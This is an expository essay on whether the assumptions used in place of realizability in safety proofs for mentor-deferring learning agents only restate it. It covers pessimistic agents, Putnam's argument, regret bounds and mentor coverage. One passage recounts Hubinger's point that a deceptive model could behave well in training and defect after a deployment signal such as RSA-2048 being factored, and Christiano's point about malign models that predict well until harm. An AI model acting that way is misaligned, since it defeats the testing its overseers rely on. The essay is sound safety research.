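# Whether the assumptions that replace realizability in safety guarantees only restate it

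## What realizability means and why mentor-deferring agents rely on it

A safety proof for a learning agent shows that an agent built in a certain way will avoid harm, or will do about as well as a trusted human, if certain assumptions hold. Proofs about cautious agents that can ask a human for help rely heavily on realizability, the assumption that the truth about the world is among the hypotheses the agent considers.

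The agents are reinforcement learners. At each step, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, a number whose total it tries to maximize. The history is the record of these steps so far. A world-model gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for any history and next action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given the history. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a set of positive weights on its world-models that sum to 1. After each step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the observation and reward that followed, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The new weights are the posterior. The agent defers when it asks a mentor, which is a human or trusted policy, to choose the action.

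For a Bayesian agent, realizability means that the true world has positive prior probability. When this fails, the agent's model is misspecified, because none of its hypotheses is true. Bayes' rule only multiplies probabilities, so a world that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that game theorists call this property a "grain of truth". They add that it is technically demanding in games, while elsewhere theorists usually assume it for convenience.

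Bayesian learning keeps one virtue without it. The agent's overall forecast ξ is a weighted average of its models' forecasts, so for any record x and any model ν with prior weight w(ν),

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x).

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, takes logarithms to show that the agent's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of ν by at most −log w(ν), on every possible record and at all times. If ν's prior weight w(ν) is one in a thousand, the excess is at most about ten bits. This guarantee covers only prediction and is agnostic, meaning that the agent predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class, whether or not any of them is true. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability, the posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities may be uncalibrated, and estimates of hidden variables or causal structure may be wrong. They also point out that the existing optimality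 results about the *actions* of AIXI, an idealized agent with a prior over all programs, all add realizability as an assumption.

### The pessimistic agent

Designers of a powerful agent cannot list every outcome it should avoid. They could let it repeat only the actions that a mentor has already taken in the same state, but a complex environment hardly ever returns to the same state. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that avoids new kinds of failure without being given a definition of failure.

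The 2020 agent has a countable class of world-models and a countable class of mentor-models, which are guesses at the mentor's policy. The world may depend on the entire history and need never revisit a state. At each step, the agent follows this procedure.

The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and keeps them from the top down until their combined weight exceeds a fixed fraction β. If β is 0.95 and four models have weights 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, the top two total only 0.90, so the agent also keeps the third, which brings the total to 0.98, and ignores the fourth.

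Next it looks for the policy with the best worst case among the models it kept. Write V(π, ν) for the value of policy π in world-model ν, meaning the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent picks the π that maximizes

min V(π, ν) over the kept models ν.

Suppose a familiar plan has values 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 in the three models, and a bold plan has values 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10. An agent that averaged the values would choose the bold plan. The pessimistic agent chooses the familiar plan because its lowest value is 0.40, while the bold plan's is 0.10. Raising β includes more models, which can lower a plan's worst-case value but never raise it.

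The agent then decides whether to act or defer to the mentor. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its posteriors and computes X, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model. Y is the worst-case value of the agent's own best policy. The agent also draws a positive random number Z, which can be arbitrarily small, and it defers if X > Y + Z. For example, if X = 0.7, Y = 0.4 and Z is uniform between 0 and 2, it defers with probability 15%. It also defers whenever Y = 0, which means that every available policy has a worst-case value of zero.

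Two of the three results that Cohen and Hutter prove concern the long run. In the limit, the value of the agent's policy is at least that of the mentor's with probability 1, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to zero. Neither result comes with a rate of convergence.

The safety result, which they call the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem, concerns any event E that has never happened and that a program can recognize within a set budget of time and memory. The class must contain every world-model within such a budget, and the true world, written μ, must be one of them. Then, with probability at least

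1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

the agent never brings E about for the first time. Either the mentor does it or nobody does. Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world and c_E is a positive constant that depends on E. In a plain-language post under the paper's title, Cohen offers "everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of E. The designers need an upper bound on how hard such an event is to compute, and no formal definition of it.

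The proof uses a modified copy of the true world μ, called μ_E, which behaves like μ until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. If μ is in the class, so is μ_E, since checking for E fits within the budget. Until E happens, the two worlds fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value, c_E. As long as μ_E is among the top models, any action that brings about E has a worst case of zero. The agent then takes another action or, if none is better, defers to the mentor.

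The prior weight of the twin is c_E times w(μ), and the smaller this weight is, the more pessimism the theorem requires. If the twin's weight is one in a million and the designers will accept a 1% chance of failure, 1 − β can be at most one in a hundred million. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long period of mentor-led actions beforehand would raise the weight of the true world, so less pessimism would be needed. In the post, though, Cohen writes that it is not clear to him how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety.

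### Where the proofs need the truth in the class

According to the post, the only assumption is that the class contains the true world. The paper also requires the class of mentor-models to contain the mentor's policy, and the proofs use these two assumptions at different points.

The results on value and on asking depend on merging of opinions. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that if a forecaster gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true distribution, then the forecaster's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Realizability guarantees this condition because, when μ has positive prior weight, the mixture ξ gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability.

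Cohen and Hutter need more than this, because their agent consults individual models as well as the mixture. They show that each model either merges with the truth or has its posterior weight go to zero, and that the limiting weights still add up to 1. After some time the top set therefore contains only models from a finite group that all merge with the truth. The worst case over that set then approaches the true value, so in the limit pessimism no longer makes the agent underestimate it.

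The agreement covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes with some regularity, so a model can be badly wrong about an action nobody tries. The mentor's turns supply data on what the mentor does, and the value result compares the agent with every pairing of a world-model and a mentor-model whose posterior weight stays away from zero. These include the pairing of the true world and the true mentor if both are in their classes. If the mentor were outside its class, the comparison would not include it, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that the agent matches that mentor.

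The safety theorem relies on 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true world, and does not use the mentor-models. Under the true world's probabilities, this quantity is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present one. It is also non-negative, so by Doob's inequality the chance that it ever grows by a factor of c is at most 1/c. A true world that starts with weight 0.1 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 0.001. The twin's weight rises and falls with the true world's, so a large enough β keeps the twin in the top set for the agent's whole lifetime, with high probability.

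This argument does not apply under misspecification. If w(μ) is zero, there is no weight to keep from falling, and the denominator in the theorem's bound becomes zero.

### Whether a large enough class settles the matter

Cohen and Hutter defend realizability by arguing that the set of all semicomputable stochastic world-models is "large enough to make this assumption innocuous". A world-model is semicomputable if a program can produce better and better lower bounds on its probabilities, though the program need not show how close those bounds are. Programs can be put in a single infinite list, so a prior can give each of these models positive weight. The list includes any theory that a physicist could simulate.

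The defence has some force, because it assumes only that the world follows some program, not that one particular theory is true. Sterkenburg objects that this is still an assumption about nature, and one that is hard to evaluate. Demski and Garrabrant worry less that the world might be uncomputable than that an agent with such a broad hypothesis class is far bigger than the world it is supposed to learn about.

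Any agent that somebody builds will run on a computer, and for such an agent the defence is open to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In 1963 Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which sought a formal measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam required a universal learning method to be computable and to eventually learn any pattern that a program can generate. Sterkenburg's earlier paper, *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), gives a short proof that no method can meet both requirements.

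For any computable method that predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, a program can generate a sequence in which the method never gives the actual next symbol a probability above one half. At each step, the program runs the method on the sequence so far. If the method gives a 1 a probability above one half, the program outputs a 0. Otherwise, it outputs a 1.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After n symbols of which k were ones, it gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). The sequence that defeats it continues with a 1 when this probability is at most 1/2 and with a 0 otherwise. The probability starts at 1/2, so the first symbol is a 1. That raises the probability to 2/3, so the next symbol is a 0, which brings it back to 1/2. The result is the obvious pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Someone can patch the rule to recognize alternation, but the patched rule is also computable,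 so another sequence defeats it.

If a Bayesian agent had given the defeating sequence any positive prior weight, its predictions would have converged, by the theorem on merging. They do not converge, so the agent must have given the sequence zero weight. Every computable Bayesian predictor therefore has at least one computable world outside its class, and realizability fails in that world.

The semicomputable class contains a universal element, one that dominates every other element, so the argument does not apply to the class itself. But a predictor needs conditional probabilities, the chance of the next symbol *given* the record so far, and these are ratios of two semicomputable quantities. Sterkenburg shows that for the universal element this ratio is not semicomputable. A program can approximate it in the limit, but cannot guarantee that the next approximation is any better than the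 last. Allowing predictors of this weaker kind does not avoid the problem, because a version of Putnam's construction works at that level and at every level above it.

Anyone using the ideal predictor must at some point stop approximating it and issue a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor that is no longer universal. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) likewise concludes that no computable approximation behaves like the ideal in the long run. Cohen and Hutter admit that their agent is intractable and hope that tractable approximations will preserve its results in practice, "or perhaps even in theory". But an approximation has a smaller class than the ideal, so in some computable worlds the theorems' realizability assumption holds for the ideal agent but not for the approximate one. This makes it hard to treat intractability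 and realizability as separate problems.

Putnam's argument establishes that some world lies outside the class, but leaves open whether ours does. The defeating sequence may seem contrived, since nature has no reason to run the agent's own code in order to contradict it. But Demski and Garrabrant give a reason to worry about our world in particular. A real agent is part of its environment, so an exact model of the environment would have to include an exact model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself. As they put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head". The agent's hypotheses must therefore leave things out, and one response accepts this and lets each hypothesis describe only part of the world.

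A world with other learners is closer to Putnam's construction, because those learners model the agent and respond to it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a class in which Bayesian agents of equal power can each have a grain of truth about the others. This requires a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) says it is hard to see what could justify the critical assumption that all players use the same oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), in which the property lets agents predict both themselves and each other, calls it "a very powerful one".

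### How misspecification can stay hidden

These problems would be less serious if a misspecified agent always showed signs of trouble before it caused harm. It sometimes does, but a small example shows why nobody should count on it.

A mentor runs a plant every day while the agent watches. The agent has two world-models with equal prior weight. In one, running the plant for a day causes harm with probability 1%, and in the other with probability 10%. Running the plant actually never causes harm until a certain trigger appears, and always causes harm from then on. Neither model includes a trigger.

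A harmless day has probability 0.99 under the 1% model and 0.90 under the other, so each such day multiplies the odds in favour of the 1% model by 1.1. After 31 harmless days the odds pass 19 to 1, which gives the 1% model more than 95% of the posterior, so an agent with β = 0.95 stops consulting the other model. After 100 harmless days the odds are 1.1^100, or about 13,800 to 1.

On day 101 the agent is in charge and the trigger appears, so running the plant is certain to cause harm. Suppose the reward is 1 for a harmless day of running, almost 0 for a harmful day, and 0.95 for a day with the plant switched off. For simplicity, the agent counts only the current day's reward. Under the one model it still consults, the chance of harm is 1%, so running has an expected reward of 0.99 and the agent runs the plant. The rule for asking the mentor doesn't prevent this, because no pairing of a world-model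 with a mentor-model has an expected reward above 0.99. X can therefore never exceed Y plus a positive number, and the probability of deference is exactly zero.

The overseers also had no evidence that the 1% model was false. If it had been true, a run of 100 harmless days would have had a probability of 0.99^100, about 37%, so the record looked ordinary. This is a silent failure, in which an assumption is false but nothing the agent or its overseers observe before the harm differs from what they would see if it were true. A longer record would hardly have helped. A standard test at the 5% level would reject the 1% model only after 299 harmless days in a row, and then only because the plant looked *safer* than the model predicted.

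The agnostic guarantee holds throughout, so the agent's overall forecast never trails the better of its two models by more than one bit. The agent also learns as designed, with each harmful day multiplying the odds in favour of the 10% model by ten. After three harmful days, that model is back in the top set, the worst case for running drops to 0.90, and the agent switches the plant off, which is too late if the harm can happen only once.

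A more pessimistic agent, with β at 0.99995, would have kept the 10% model all along and left the plant off with or without the trigger. If a day off gives a reward of only 0.85, running the plant has a higher expected reward under both models, so the agent runs it at every setting of β.

Suppose the class also contains a third model, which describes the trigger correctly and has a prior weight of one in a million. Cohen and Hutter's intended class would contain such a model for any trigger that a program can recognize. After 100 harmless days, the model's posterior weight is about 5.5 in a million, still far too small for an agent with β = 0.95 to consult it. An agent with β = 0.999995 does consult it, finds that the worst-case value of running the plant is now almost zero, and leaves the plant off even when the reward for a day off is only 0.85. Some setting of β therefore protects the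 plant when the class contains the true model, however small its prior weight, whereas no setting does in the two-model version with the same rewards.

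## How to tell whether a new assumption restates realizability

Even an agent whose class contains the true world may have no safe way to act. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which from what it has seen.

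Let the high reward be 1 per step and the low reward 0. If the agent picks the first action with probability p, its expected reward per step is p in the world where that action leads to Heaven and 1 − p in the world where it leads to Hell. One of these numbers is at most 1/2. The best policy earns 1 per step, so over T steps the agent's regret, the gap between its expected reward and the best policy's, is at least T/2 in one of the two worlds. The agent learns which world it is in only after its first action has determined all its rewards.

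Realizability doesn't help here. Even if the agent's class contains both worlds with equal weight, and so certainly includes the true one, its chance of Hell is still one half. A useful guarantee needs a further assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the usual ones into three families: the agent can recover from every error, it knows in advance what is safe, or it can ask for help. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent combines realizability with help from a mentor.

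### Why an agent sure to become optimal must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even a weaker promise is dangerous, for example that the agent does well in the end, whatever happens along the way. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world, the gap between the value of its policy and the value of the best policy *from its present position* goes to zero with probability 1. An agent in a trap, a state from which good outcomes can no longer be reached, meets this standard easily because no other policy would do better from there.

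Cohen and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal agent will carry out any computable plan infinitely often, for any finite number of steps in a row, in any recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent stopped after n tries. Some other computable world matches the true one until try n + 1 and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards. Because the agent never makes that try, it sees the same data in both worlds, and in the second it repeatedly passes up the maximum reward. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof uses the same kind of alternative world, but with the minimum reward instead of the maximum.

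The proof needs one condition on the true world, that no course of action has a value approaching the maximum. Cohen and colleagues call this condition "No Heaven" and add that the existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even when it fails.

It follows that any event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that from some time on there is no recurring, recognizable opportunity to cause it with any fixed probability. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it survives n attempts with probability 0.99^n, which is below 1% after 459 attempts and goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible, since a capable agent in the real world could normally find some way to destroy itself.

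A Bayesian agent can avoid this outcome by giving up exploration. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on, and the prior gives half its weight to the hypothesis that the switch never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action immediately raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the hypothesis that the switch never comes rises to a weight of 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the switch comes at step 200, the agent gets only half the reward available from then on, even though the true world was in the class all along.

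Cohen and colleagues give up optimality as the goal. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and, in the limit, does at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes the world is computable and the mentor's policy is in the agent's class of mentor-models, so it assumes realizability twice.

### The trivial charge and the substantive one

When a new proof is presented as not needing realizability, a sceptic may object that it still assumes realizability in another form. One version of this objection is always correct.

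Safety guarantees have the form "for every world in C, the chance of harm is at most δ", so they cover our world only if it is in C. Any assumption, such as "no mistake is permanent", holds in some set of worlds. If C is that set, the assumption is equivalent to "our world is in C", which is realizability for C.

A Bayesian might object that realizability was about prior weights, while this is about membership of a set. But guarantees of the two kinds convert into each other. Let F(ν) be the chance of harm when the agent runs in world ν. If F(ν) ≤ δ for every ν in C, then the average of F under any prior on C is also at most δ. Conversely, suppose only the average is small:

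Σ w(ν) · F(ν) ≤ δ.

None of the terms is negative, so each is at most δ, and F(ν) ≤ δ / w(ν) for every world with positive weight. If the average chance of harm is one in a million, a world with a weight of one in a thousand has a chance of harm of at most one in a thousand. For a world with a weight of one in a million, the bound is 1, which any probability satisfies. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem has the same form.

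In Heaven or Hell, the worst-case guarantee and the average guarantee are equal. Under an even prior every policy averages 1/2 per step, and an agent that tosses a fair coin expects 1/2 in both worlds. More generally, von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that if there are finitely many worlds and policies and the agent may randomize, the best worst-case guarantee equals the best average under the least favourable prior.

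But the trivial charge applies equally to every assumption, so it can't show which ones restate realizability. "The boiler stays below 200 degrees" and "the world is one of these two programs" both claim that the truth lies in some set, yet an engineer would much rather rely on the claim about the boiler. The charge also treats two different kinds of set as the same. A Bayesian agent's class consists of hypotheses that the agent stores and compares with its data. The set C in a theorem needs no prior and need not appear anywhere in the agent. For example, a thermostat works in every house with a strong enough heater, even though it contains no model of any house.

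A substitute assumption restates realizability in substance if it demands as much as realizability did, about the same object or another one, and is no easier to check. Both conditions matter because a demanding assumption may still be acceptable if engineers can make it true, for example by adding a valve or a spare part.

A restatement of realizability can be hard to spot because it may not mention a world-model. For example, a proof might assume that the agent always notices when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters. Deciding which differences matter may require as much knowledge of the world as a correct model would.

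Five questions help to decide such cases.

1. Which object must lie in which class?
2. Is there a world that satisfies the new assumption but not the old one?
3. Can people make the assumption true, or test it, before deployment?
4. If it is false, does evidence arrive before the harm?
5. How fast does the bound worsen as the violation grows?

Questions 1 and 2 compare what two assumptions require. Questions 3 and 4 concern who can find out that an assumption is false, and when. Question 5 matters because assumptions about real systems rarely hold exactly.

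### The five questions applied to realizability

The proof for the pessimistic agent needs the agent's set of world-models to contain the truth about the entire world. Other proofs need the truth about something smaller. In the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen (2021) describes an agent that imitates a human demonstrator and asks for help when its plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. Only the demonstrator's policy needs positive prior weight. Cohen points out that the agent therefore doesn't face the difficulty of modeling a world that contains itself, because the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator.

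He also thinks the difficulty is small in theory for an agent that models the whole world. As long as the walls of the agent's computer hold, a model of the world outside the computer that assumes they hold is as true as a model of everything. Such a model doesn't need to contain the agent. This deals with the agent's own hardware, but not other learners that respond to the agent.

Assuming realizability only for a smaller object can also make the truth about that object less useful. Plaut and colleagues assume that their mentor's policy lies in a known class, and they note that this implies nothing about how much reward the mentor earns. An agent could therefore learn the mentor's policy perfectly even if that policy is reckless.

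If the new assumption is realizability for the same class, no world can satisfy it and violate realizability. If it is realizability for a larger class, some worlds can. For example, a plant that causes harm on 5% of days lies outside a class with only a 1% model and a 10% model, but inside a class with every rate from 1% to 10%. An assumption of a different kind, such as that no mistake is permanent, may only overlap with realizability. Suppose a world runs Putnam's construction against the agent's weather forecasts, and a wrong forecast loses the agent one unit of reward and has no other effect. No mistake is permanent in that world, but it lies outside the agent's class. In Heaven or Hell, with both worlds in the class, realizability holds but a mistake is permanent, so neither assumption implies the other. Because the forecasting world is contrived, it is worth also checking whether any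 plausible worlds satisfy one assumption and violate the other.

People can make realizability true by building the world to fit the class, for example by running an agent in a simulator whose program is one of the agent's hypotheses. Outside the simulator, they can only enlarge the class, and Putnam's argument limits how far that can go. Data can count against every model in the class, but a good fit so far doesn't show that the class contains the truth.

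Overseers would notice a class that predicts ordinary days badly, but the harm may still come without warning, as in the example of the plant with the hidden trigger. Cohen's imitator has the same weakness. It asks for help when its models disagree, so having the true model in the class with enough weight ensures that it asks before acting on a harmful false prediction. Without the true model, the remaining models may all agree on the false prediction, and the agent goes ahead.

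The answer to the fifth question differs for prediction and safety. When the weight of the true world falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the bound on the agent's extra prediction loss doubles, from about 10 bits to about 20, while the bound on the chance of harm grows a thousandfold.

In the comments on Cohen's post, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an example in which the number of requests for help grows just as fast. There are N equally likely hypotheses about the demonstrator, one of them true, and N risky decisions. On one decision, which the agent cannot identify in advance, all the false hypotheses make the same disastrous prediction. On every other decision, all but one of the false hypotheses predict correctly, and the remaining one predicts that the correct action would be disastrous. So on every decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others,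 and the agent cannot tell whether that hypothesis is the true one. It has to ask for help on all N decisions, and N is 1 divided by the prior weight of the true hypothesis.

Cohen agreed, and said that the bound he had proved was even worse, but he found the example "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world. He argued that most false models would get some ordinary observation wrong early on, and that if each observation removes half of them, the number of requests grows only with the logarithm of N. Christiano answered that the argument would then depend mostly on this step, and that somebody should formalize it. He also expected competent malign models, which predict well until a false prediction would do harm, to make very few mistakes before then.

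Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method that asks less often. It assumes a known lower limit δ on the prior weight of the true hypothesis and a known upper limit ε on the total prior weight of the malign hypotheses. To predict a 0 or 1, the agent adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that favor each answer. If one answer leads by more than ε, the malign hypotheses cannot have decided the result, and the agent follows that answer. It also acts if all the surviving hypotheses agree, and otherwise it asks.

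At first, each request removes about half of the surviving weight. Once that weight is down to around ε, each request still removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more. The total number of requests is on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, the method needs about a thousand requests, compared with a million in Christiano's example. Christiano accepted the argument for deterministic humans, but he gave significant probability to ε/δ being 2^100 or more. The method also reduces the number of requests by adding an assumption, the limit on malign weight, which would have to be tested with the same five questions.

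The points above apply when the true world has a small positive weight. If its weight is zero, the safety bound no longer holds, even if some model is *nearly* right. Prediction error can still be bounded in that case. If a model's forecasts lose an average of d more bits per step than the truth, the agent's expected extra loss over T steps is at most dT plus the logarithmic term. But d can be tiny while the danger is large. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance to a disaster that is in fact certain, and predicts perfectly on the other 999 days out of a thousand. It loses 6.6 bits on the day of the disaster, which averages less than 0.007 bits a day over the whole period.

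### Agnostic guarantees weaken the promise

Some proofs drop realizability without replacing it. They give an agnostic guarantee, which means only that the agent will do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its class. Learning theorists have studied such guarantees closely for agents that predict the correct action at each step, and Plaut and colleagues compare the usual bounds.

Suppose there are two possible actions and 1,024 policies, one of which is always correct. An agent that follows the majority of the policies it has not yet refuted will make at most 10 mistakes ever, because each mistake refutes at least half of the remaining policies. For infinite classes, the Littlestone dimension, a measure of the class's richness, replaces the 10, and the bound still doesn't grow with time. If no policy is always correct, the typical bound on how many more mistakes the agent makes than the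 best policy in the class grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of decisions.

Ignoring constants, a √T bound allows the agent about 100 more mistakes over 10,000 steps than the best policy in its class. If that policy is wrong on 5% of steps, it makes 500 mistakes, and the agent may make about 600. The agent's error rate still approaches 5% over time, as guaranteed. But suppose each mistake has a one in a thousand chance of being fatal. An agent that makes 10 mistakes survives with probability 99%, while one that makes 600 survives with probability 55%. The best policy itself survives with probability only 61%, so performing nearly as well as it does provides little safety.

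This kind of regret also doesn't count the reward an agent misses by being stuck in a trap, because it evaluates the agent and the best policy on the same sequence of states, the one the agent actually meets. An agent in Hell therefore has no regret for being there, since the best policy is evaluated in Hell too. Plaut and colleagues found the √T bounds too weak for their result on worlds with permanent mistakes, so they use the stronger bounds that hold when the mentor's policy is in the class.

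An agnostic guarantee is valuable when there is reason to think that some policy in the class is good. That is also an assumption, but it can be much weaker than realizability, because it requires the class to contain a good enough policy rather than a true model of the world. For example, "switch the plant off whenever a reading is unusual" may be a good policy in many worlds that nobody has modelled.

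### Hubinger and Kosoy on the weak point

Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* also argued about whether realizability is the real weakness of such proofs. Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term "inner alignment" (getting a trained model to pursue the goal its training rewarded), first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the model as a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew this objection after Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explained that the Bayesian updating represented the training process, which selects among models. Hubinger still thought that most of the danger lay in the ways neural network training is *not* Bayesian.

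Kosoy suggested applying the idea to neural networks by training a predictor on many synthetic worlds sampled from a prior that favours simple programs. The predictor would earn reward for accurate predictions and nothing for asking the user, and its errors in training would harm nobody. Under realizability, she argued, the real world is one more sample from the same prior, so the predictor cannot distinguish deployment from training and therefore cannot behave well in training and badly in deployment.

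Hubinger replied that any competitive system would have access to text from the internet. It could work out the date, or whether anyone had factored RSA-2048, a very large number from a cryptographic challenge, and a deceptive model could wait for such a sign. He found it "cold comfort" that the class contained a correct model if the training process found a deceptive one first. Kosoy answered that his intuition came from realizability being false, and that he should therefore concede that the main weakness was realizability, not the difference between deep learning and Bayesian inference.

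Hubinger took realizability to mean only that the true model has positive prior probability, and he couldn't see how that would help if a deceptive model had a higher prior probability. Kosoy explained that in a Bayesian setting the bounds scale with the prior probability of the true world, so one can in effect pretend the world was sampled from the prior. Hubinger agreed that the difficulty lay in realizability under that definition, and he seriously questioned whether such an assumption would apply in practice.

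The two meanings differ by a factor of 1/w(μ), the same factor that converts an average guarantee into one for a single world. Kosoy estimated that testing a system in n synthetic worlds can reduce its chance of failure, averaged over the prior, to the order of 1/n. For a true world μ with weight w(μ), the bound is about 1/(n·w(μ)). If that weight is one in a million, designers need about a hundred million synthetic worlds for a 1% bound.

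Hubinger's example also supports Kosoy's diagnosis. If the real world has a feature that appears in only one synthetic world in a billion, the real world's prior weight is at most one in a billion. A model that can reliably recognize deployment detects such a feature, and the guarantee weakens as the feature becomes rarer in training.

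## Assuming a mentor who avoids disaster and shows good actions

In Heaven or Hell, the agent doesn't have to gamble if it can ask somebody who knows where each action leads. Mentor coverage is the assumption that the mentor's behaviour includes the good actions the agent needs and excludes the disastrous ones. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) thinks this is a mild assumption for tasks that people can already do, because people who do them must know how to avoid the traps. Much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down, so her agent learns it by asking.

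### Kosoy's agent and its sane mentor

Kosoy's agent acts in a world with finitely many states and actions, and it always sees which state it is in. At each step it either acts or defers to the mentor. When it defers, the mentor's action affects the world just as the same action by the agent would have, and the agent sees which action the mentor chose.

Kosoy calls a mentor ε-sane if, in every state, the mentor never takes an action that lowers the reward still achievable in the long run, and takes a long-run optimal action with probability above ε. Earlier versions of the theory assumed much more. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the mentor knows both the world and the reward function. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that earlier versions also required the optimal action to be the mentor's most likely choice.

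A sane mentor can still perform badly. Suppose there are ten actions, all safe, and one gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0. A mentor who chooses at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1, and averages a reward of 0.1 per step. An agent that always deferred would do no better. Kosoy's agent has to learn which of the mentor's safe actions are also good.

The agent starts with N equally weighted hypotheses, each pairing a world-model with a model of a mentor who is ε-sane in that world. At intervals it draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, and for a fixed number of steps it tries to follow the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks the other surviving hypotheses and defers if any of them implies that the mentor never takes this action in this state. After each step it updates the weights and drops any hypothesis whose weight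 has fallen below a threshold η.

As long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, it only takes actions that the real mentor sometimes takes in the same state. A sane mentor never enters a trap, so the agent doesn't either.

The agent defers only when its hypotheses disagree about the mentor, so it learns something from each answer. Kosoy shows that a deferral yields information of the order of ηε on average. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of deferrals is of the order of ln N/(ηε). With ten hypotheses, η = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this is about 23,000, ignoring a constant factor. A higher threshold η would mean fewer deferrals but a greater risk of dropping the true hypothesis. That risk is at most η(N − 1) on average over the hypotheses, or 0.9% here.

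With suitable settings, and a discount factor γ close enough to 1, the agent's regret satisfies

regret < C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4)

for every hypothesis in the set. Here A is the number of actions, C is a constant, and t measures the cost of an ordinary, recoverable mistake. Regret is on a scale from 0 to 1 and compares the agent with the best possible policy, not with the mentor.

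The agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to it. As the horizon grows, the regret bound goes to zero. If ε halves, a horizon twice as long is enough to restore the bound. If N doubles, the horizon must be more than 64 times as long. The number of deferrals grows with the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long requires about ten times as many deferrals.

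### Coverage without the right hypotheses

Kosoy proves this bound for every pair of world and mentor in the set, and proves nothing about other pairs. Her theorem therefore assumes realizability for the world and the mentor together, and it also assumes coverage.

A sane mentor doesn't protect an agent whose hypotheses are all wrong. Suppose a mentor never opens a certain drain at night, because that would permanently flood the cellar, but all the agent's hypotheses imply that the mentor sometimes opens it at night. Because the hypotheses agree, the agent has no reason to defer, and it opens the drain if the hypothesis it is following calls for that. The mentor met both of Kosoy's conditions and would have prevented the flood if the agent had asked. The data may instead refute every hypothesis. The agent's updating rule then divides by zero, and Kosoy notes that its behaviour after that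 can be arbitrary.

Rohin Shah suggested to Kosoy that the main difficulty seemed to be having the right hypotheses in the first place. She replied that the set should ultimately be something like a universal prior. She didn't expect choosing it to be harder for a safe agent than for a capable one, since any agent powerful enough to be dangerous must model people anyway. She may be right about the effort involved, but the theorem still depends on the truth being in the set. The regret bound also grows with the size of the set. At a given horizon, going from ten hypotheses to a million multiplies the bound by more than 30 million.

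The mentor must also have no chance of taking an unsafe action. Cohen asked Kosoy about a trap that the mentor falls into with a probability of one in a billion, and she confirmed that the theorem then puts no limit on the agent's chance of falling in. The agent checks only whether the mentor *ever* takes an action, so it treats an action the mentor takes once in a billion steps the same as one the mentor takes often. Kosoy said it would be straightforward to extend the result to a mentor who takes unsafe actions with some probability far below ε.

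### The Golden Handcuffs agent

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proposed the Golden Handcuffs agent, whose safety theorem does not require the true world to be in its class of world-models. Like the pessimistic agent of 2020, it can face a world that depends on the entire history, and it hands control to a mentor when its prospects look bad. But it averages over its world-models instead of taking the worst case.

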